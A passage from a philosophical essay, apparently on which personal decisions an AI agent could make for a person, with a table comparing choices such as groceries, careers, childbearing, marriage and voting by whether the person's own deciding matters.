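The Act shows that a legal system can protect the act of deciding separately from the quality of the result. It doesn't prove that these choices must always stay with the person, since Parliament could change the list, and in many societies parents have arranged marriages with little say from the couple. The Act also covers people who can't decide, while Helen could decide but might prefer not to. Little of what Helen's agent buys involves a choice where deciding matters apart from the result, though a letter of condolence might.

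| Judgment | Would more data help? | Is there yet a fact to know? | Does it matter that the person decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's weekly groceries | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| A career, if the options are on a par | No | On Chang's view, not until she commits | On Chang's view, yes, unless she would be content to drift |
| Having a first child | Partly, by showing how it went for similar people | Only in part, since it depends on the child | Yes, mainly because she can't undo it and it commits her body and her life |
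| Treatment for an unconscious patient | Yes, up to a point | Sometimes, if the patient had a view | She can't decide now, but may have said who should |
| Antibiotics for Margo | Very little | Yes, but her earlier and present wishes conflict | Yes, but people disagree about which of her wishes is her decision |
| Marriage and voting | It would improve the prediction, but a prediction is not consent or a vote | Often | Yes, however accurate the substitute |
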